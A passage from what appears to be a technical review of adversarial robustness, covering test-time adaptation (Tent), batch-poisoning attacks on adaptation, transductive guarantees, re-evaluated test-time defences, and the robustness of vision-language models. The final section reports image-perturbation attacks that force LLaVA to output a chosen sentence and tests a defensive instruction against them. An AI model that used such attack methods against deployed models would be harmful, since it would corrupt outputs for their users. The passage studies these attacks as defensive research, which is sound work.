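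Merging networks selectively should help if different weights matter for different objectives. *Tug-of-War No More* (Dong, Qu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two fine-tuned versions of a pretrained model, one ordinary and one adversarial. The difference between a version's weights and the original weights is its task vector. When a fraction of each task vector was added to the original model, gains in robust accuracy lowered clean accuracy by a nearly proportional amount. The paper's method uses gradients to estimate which weights can change without harming performance on the other objective, keeps those changes and suppresses the rest. This improved the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy, the two scores it targets. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* also restricts which weights adversarial training may change, and includes tests on shifted data.

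### Predictions about data and network size

The theories of limited data predicted that more training pictures would narrow the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and on CIFAR-10 they have. RobustBench's ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy, 9.5 points more than the WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone but only 1.1 points more than the current leader. The 1.1-point difference understates the gap, because the ordinary network was smaller and trained without the generated pictures, and the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100%. Nobody has yet shown whether the gap would close completely with more data or level off above zero. That result would distinguish a shortage of data from the kind of conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described.

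Network size and data need to grow together, as the law of robustness suggested, but this is weak support for the law because language models trained without attacks show much the same balance between size and data. Taken literally, the law would require about $9\times10^{11}$ weights to fit 300 million noisy CIFAR-10 pictures smoothly, thousands of times more than these networks have. It also applies only to networks that memorise noise in their labels, and a network that sees most pictures once or twice has little chance to memorise it.

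The gap between accuracy with and without an attack has been much harder to close. The leading CIFAR-10 network loses 20 points under an attack with the standard budget, and people do far better on the same pictures. At half that budget, Delta-CLIP loses 15 points on ImageNet, 20 on ObjectNet and 25 on ImageNet-A. More compute reduces these losses only slowly. If the scaling law is even roughly right, any large improvement will have to come from better training methods or architectures.

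## Frozen predictors compared with predictors that adapt at test time

At test time, a frozen network cannot change how much it relies on each feature. The example with a core feature, a spurious feature and 100 weak ones shows the disadvantage of this. The table compares four frozen predictors with an informed one, which receives information before each batch about whether the inputs have shifted and whether an attacker is present.

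| Predictor | No shift, no attack | Shift | Attack | Shift and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Spurious feature | 95% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Majority vote of these three | 99.2% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 42.6% |
| Informed predictor | 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% | 85% |

The informed predictor uses the weak features when there is no attack, the spurious feature under attack, and the core feature when attack and shift coincide. In each column, some frozen predictor matches it, but none matches it in all four, because reaching 95% accuracy under attack requires following the spurious feature, which fails after the shift. This part of the conflict therefore comes from freezing. The informed predictor still loses 5 points under attack and 15 under both changes, because the attacker has destroyed the information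 in the weak features and adapting cannot restore it.

Nobody tells a deployed system which column it is in, but an unlabelled batch of test inputs contains some of this information. The core and spurious features agree when both are right or both are wrong. Before the shift this happens on

$$0.85\times0.95+0.15\times0.05=81.5\%$$

of inputs, and after it on 50%. With 100 inputs, a cut-off at 66% agreement would confuse the two distributions in at most about one batch in a thousand. A predictor that had been following the spurious feature could then switch to the core feature, raising its accuracy on shifted data from 50% to 85%. That is still below the 99.9% that the weak features give without an attack, so the switch makes sense only if an attacker may be present.

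The agreement rate also doesn't show which of the two features has failed. The designer may know this in advance, or a third source of information may show it. Without an attack, the average of the weak features can serve as that source. It agrees with the core feature on about 85% of shifted inputs and with the spurious feature on 50%, so the spurious feature must be the unreliable one. An attacker who erases the weak features also removes this evidence.

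### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a widely used method for adapting a network to unlabelled test pictures. It adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. For two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, and 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, the network's more confident predictions were more often right, and heavier corruption made it less confident. Low entropy can therefore serve as a rough substitute for labels.

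Tent changes only the normalisation layers. For each internal signal $x$, such a layer computes

$$x'=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift learned in training. Together the scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Tent discards the training values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and then repeats these steps.

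1. Run a batch of test pictures through the network, computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in each layer from the batch itself.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Average the entropy of the predictions over the batch.
4. Change every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers this average, and keep all other weights fixed.
5. Use the new values for the next batch.

The batch is necessary because optimising a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give the most probable class a probability of 1. That solution is harder to reach with a batch because the same scales and shifts apply to every picture in it.

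The gains on corrupted images were large. The CIFAR figures below are for the most severe corruptions. In those experiments, Tent updated the network on the test images before making its final predictions.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 59.2% | 32.8% |
| New means and standard deviations only | 82.7% | 57.4% |
| Tent | 85.7% | 62.7% |

Most of the improvement came from recomputing the means and standard deviations, and lowering the entropy added three to five points. On ImageNet-C, Tent reached 56.0% accuracy while classifying pictures as they arrived, without increasing the error on uncorrupted pictures. The best frozen ResNet-50 in the comparison reached 52.6% and needed extra training on noise and on pictures in other styles. A frozen vision transformer trained with AdvProp has since reached 70.4% on ImageNet-C, so the 2020 comparison does not show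 that frozen networks must do worse than adaptive ones.

Tent brought no improvement on two natural shifts, ImageNet-V2 and a newly collected version of CIFAR-10. Adapting networks from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits reduced the error rate from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the test set, but adapting in the opposite direction raised it from 71.3% to 79.8%. A network that is wrong about most of a batch can lower its entropy by becoming more confident in its mistakes. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes how such errors can accumulate as adaptation continues, and cites evidence that adapting on very uncertain images can reduce accuracy.

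Tent would not repair the broken correlation in the three-source example either. Suppose an attacker has erased the weak features, and the predictor combines the core and spurious features optimally for the training distribution. When they disagree, it follows the spurious feature with 77% confidence. After the shift, each feature is still $+1$ or $-1$ with equal frequency, so recomputing its mean and standard deviation changes nothing. Entropy is highest where the features disagree, and the gradient lowers it by giving the spurious feature more weight and the core feature less. Accuracy stays at 50%. The batch contains evidence that the correlation has broken, but Tent's objective doesn't use it.

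### What adaptation exposes to an attacker

When a network adapts to a batch, the label it gives each picture depends on the other pictures in the batch. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that someone who controls a few pictures in a batch can therefore cause errors on the unaltered ones, a weakness that frozen networks do not have.

The tests used batches of 200 moderately corrupted pictures. On ImageNet-C, replacing 10% of a batch with malicious pictures raised Tent's error on the rest from 45.5% to 75.0%. On CIFAR-10-C, replacing 20% raised it from 10.5% to 27.0%. A method that recomputed only the means and standard deviations was about equally vulnerable. The attacker knew the network and could see the other pictures in the batch, which would often be difficult in practice.

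Starting from an adversarially trained network reduced the damage, as did blending the batch's means and variances with those from training, but neither eliminated it. Blending in effect partly freezes the network, and a suitable blend kept most of the accuracy gained from adaptation.

The agreement test in the three-source example has the same weakness. An attacker who contributes about 20 inputs with disagreeing features to a batch of 100 can pull the agreement rate below the cut-off when there has been no shift. If the predictor then switches to the core feature, its accuracy under attack drops from 95% to 85%. An attacker can also hide a real shift with about 32 inputs whose features agree, which lowers accuracy by 35 points. The usual definition of robust accuracy doesn't cover this risk, because under it the attacker changes only the picture being classified.

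### A guarantee from seeing the test inputs

Adaptation can also help against an attacker, at least in theory. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that receives $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled test inputs from the same distribution. The attacker knows the learner's method and may move every test input by up to $\varepsilon$ before the learner sees it. The learner then searches a fixed class of functions for one that meets two conditions.

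1. It labels every training input correctly, and gives the same label to everything within $\varepsilon$ of that input.
2. It gives a constant label to everything within $\varepsilon$ of each test input as received.

The second condition needs no test labels. The learner never sees the original version of each test input, but the original lies within $\varepsilon$ of the altered one, so the function gives both the same label. The function therefore makes the same errors on the altered inputs as on the originals, which are a random sample from the training distribution.

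Standard counting arguments now apply. A function that makes $k$ mistakes on all $2n$ original inputs could pass the first condition only if every mistake happened to fall in the test half, which has a probability of at most $2^{-k}$. Summing over the different labellings that the class can produce gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \frac{v\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

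Here $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If $v=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the error is at most 1.5% with 95% confidence.

For learners that must produce a frozen function, the best bounds that Montasser and colleagues knew of require a number of examples that grows exponentially with $v$. The difference comes from the order of moves, because an attacker can search a frozen function for weak spots after training, whereas a learner that adapts at test time chooses its function after the attacker has perturbed every test input. In ordinary learning the order makes little difference, because a learner can set aside some training examples and treat them as a test set. That fails here because the learner would need perturbed versions of those examples, chosen by an attacker who was targeting the whole set. But the comparison is between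 upper bounds, so it does not prove that frozen predictors need more data, which Montasser and colleagues present only as a possibility.

The guarantee also covers the test set as a whole, not any particular input. In the calculation above, up to 150 of the 10,000 answers may be wrong, and the attacker may influence which ones. Similarly, in the three-source example, if the attacker reverses the weak features of only 5% of the inputs, a predictor that follows those features is still right about 95% of the time but wrong on nearly every input the attacker picked.

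The bound also has a more serious restriction, since it assumes the class contains a function with no errors at a budget of $2\varepsilon$. The budget is doubled because the function must be constant up to $\varepsilon$ from the altered input, which may itself be $\varepsilon$ from the original. If no such function exists, the guaranteed error is twice the lowest robust error in the class at $2\varepsilon$, plus a term that shrinks with more data. If the best function in the class were the leading CIFAR-10 network, which has 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, the theorem would guarantee at most 47% accuracy at 4/255. The frozen network itself presumably scores above 73.7% at that smaller budget. The theorem therefore explains how seeing the test set could help, but its guarantee for current image networks is lower than the accuracy they already achieve.

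This theorem also assumes that training and test inputs come from one distribution, so it doesn't cover shifts. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) also covers arbitrary test inputs, provided that the predictor may decline to answer. Its algorithm, Rejectron, trains one classifier and looks for others that agree with it on the training inputs but often disagree on the test inputs. It declines to label any input on which they differ. For example, in the version of Waterbirds where bird and background always match in training, Rejectron could decline to label a waterbird on land, whereas a frozen network has to label it and may rely on the background. Clean, OOD and robust accuracy would count a refusal as an error.

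### Defences that optimise for each picture

Most defences that do extra computation at test time are much simpler than a learner that searches for a new function. They run an optimisation on a single image, usually to clean it up before a frozen network classifies it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine of them with attacks designed for each defence and found that all nine had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The table shows seven of them, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

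| What the defence does | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | Frozen network alone | Computing time compared with the frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer designed to settle into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Attacks the network's own prediction | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Makes the network more confident in its prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
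| Removes signs of an attack found by a second network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores consistency between altered views, using other pictures | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Makes the labels of altered views agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Four of the defences made the network they protected less robust. The generative model made a network without adversarial training 33.7 points more robust, but adversarially trained networks do considerably better with no extra computation at test time.

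Some of the original errors arose because AutoAttack, the standard attack software, returns a picture unaltered when its attack fails. Several studies had attacked the frozen network and then passed the results to the defended one, so much of their test consisted of clean pictures. This procedure gave 60.9% robust accuracy for the defence in the top row. Accuracy fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues kept the most damaging perturbation found for every picture, even if it had not fooled the frozen network.

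The defence that raises confidence could not have worked, because it moves the image towards the label the network already prefers and so, apart from rounding errors, cannot correct a wrong answer. It only makes the loss nearly flat, which leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. Under an attack that uses only the final label, the network had 66.6% robust accuracy with or without the defence, and another attack reduced both versions to 63.7%.

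The failure of these defences shows that extra computation can easily make a defence look more robust than it is. It shows little about learners that use a whole test set, because most of these defences keep their weights fixed and process each image separately.

Recent test-time defences for CLIP again report large gains. Some adjust the text prompts that CLIP compares with the picture. *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses among several learned prompts for each input and reports an average robustness gain of at least 30.2% over earlier prompt-tuning methods. *R-TPT* (2025) reports much better clean accuracy than defences applied during training, and further robustness gains when combined with them. *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* adjusts the picture instead. Over 14 datasets, its method raised the average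 accuracy under attack of a CLIP encoder hardened with TeCoA from 32.9% to 41.4%, and lowered clean accuracy by one point. The attacks used for that figure did not account for the defence, as was the case for many of the earlier gains, so the figure is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows about the defence. The study also tested ImageNet classifiers with attacks tailored to its defence, following the procedure of Croce and colleagues.

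### A network that is told the threat level

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) gave a network the attacker's budget as a second input. An added network, which increases the number of weights by 4.6%, turns the budget into a scale and a shift for each internal signal. Tent makes the same kind of adjustment, but bases it on the test pictures instead of a supplied number. During training, the budget varies at random, and the network receives the same budget that the attacker uses.

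Giving the trained network a true, a fixed or a false budget is an unusually direct way to measure how much freezing reduces performance. These scores are for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
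| Conditioned, given the true budget | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| Conditioned, always given 8/255 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% |
| Conditioned, always given zero | 93.9% | 86.6% | 74.5% | 44.9% | 11.7% |

With its second input held at 8/255, the network is an ordinary frozen predictor with 87.4% clean accuracy. Setting that input to indicate that there is no attack raises clean accuracy by 6.4 points, which closes most of the gap to the 95.1% reached by ordinary training. Anyone who knew there was no attack could get the full 95.1% by running the ordinary network instead. But the result shows that one set of weights can support both more accurate and more robust behaviour with small adjustments, so accurate and stable features can largely coexist in the same network. The true budget is not always the best setting, since at 4/255 the network does better with the input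 set to 8/255.

The scores under stronger attacks are less favourable. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the best specialised network at every budget and under every attack, but their own AutoAttack results contradict this. At 8/255, the conditioned ResNet-18 has 25.3% robust accuracy, against 31.3% for the network trained at that budget. With a WideResNet-28-10, the figures are 24.5% and 37.5%. Under AutoAttack, the smaller conditioned network loses about six points of robust accuracy and gains ten of clean accuracy, while the larger one loses 13 and gains eight. The specialised networks are also weak, since RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 with 52.5% robust accuracy.

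If the network is set for no attack and an attacker uses a budget of 8/255, accuracy falls to 11.7% (bottom row of the table). Hou and Liu leave estimating the budget to future work. A detector could estimate it, but an attacker would then try to fool the detector too, and the detector and the network together would again form one frozen function.

### More computation with fixed weights

A model that reasons in text before answering can use more or less computation on the same picture without changing its weights. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made language models more resistant to many text attacks but helped much less against altered pictures. Attacks using pictures optimised against a different model succeeded against OpenAI's o1-v 46% of the time, and this fell only to 39% at the longest reasoning they showed.

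McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, offer the explanation that extra computation helps a model follow an instruction such as "ignore the text in the image" only if the model still represents the attacked picture reasonably well. They therefore predicted that extra computation would help most in models that are already robust.

The test used three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. One had an ordinary CLIP encoder, another had an encoder hardened with FARE, and the third had adversarial training throughout. An attacker with a perturbation budget of 16/255 tried to make each model produce a chosen sentence. Robustness was measured by the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce that sentence.

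| Model | Attacker's loss without a defensive instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary encoder | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| LLaVA, FARE encoder | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| LLaVA, adversarial training throughout | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the most robust model. Each figure is the average of two runs after 300 attack steps, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The models also differ in their training data, so it is hard to attribute the difference to robustness alone.

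A further experiment avoids that problem by comparing two versions of one model. InternVL 3.5, which reasons before it answers, gained little robustness from longer reasoning. After McDonald and colleagues hardened its vision encoder, longer reasoning helped significantly on the same set of attacked pictures. For one picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning and identified the insect. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and answered wrongly.

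The less robust models also benefited from extra computation when the attacker's budget was smaller, as expected from the explanation. The benefit therefore depends on training before deployment. If a model has fixed weights and no randomness, longer reasoning can bring it closer to a limit that applies to every function, but cannot make it exceed that limit.
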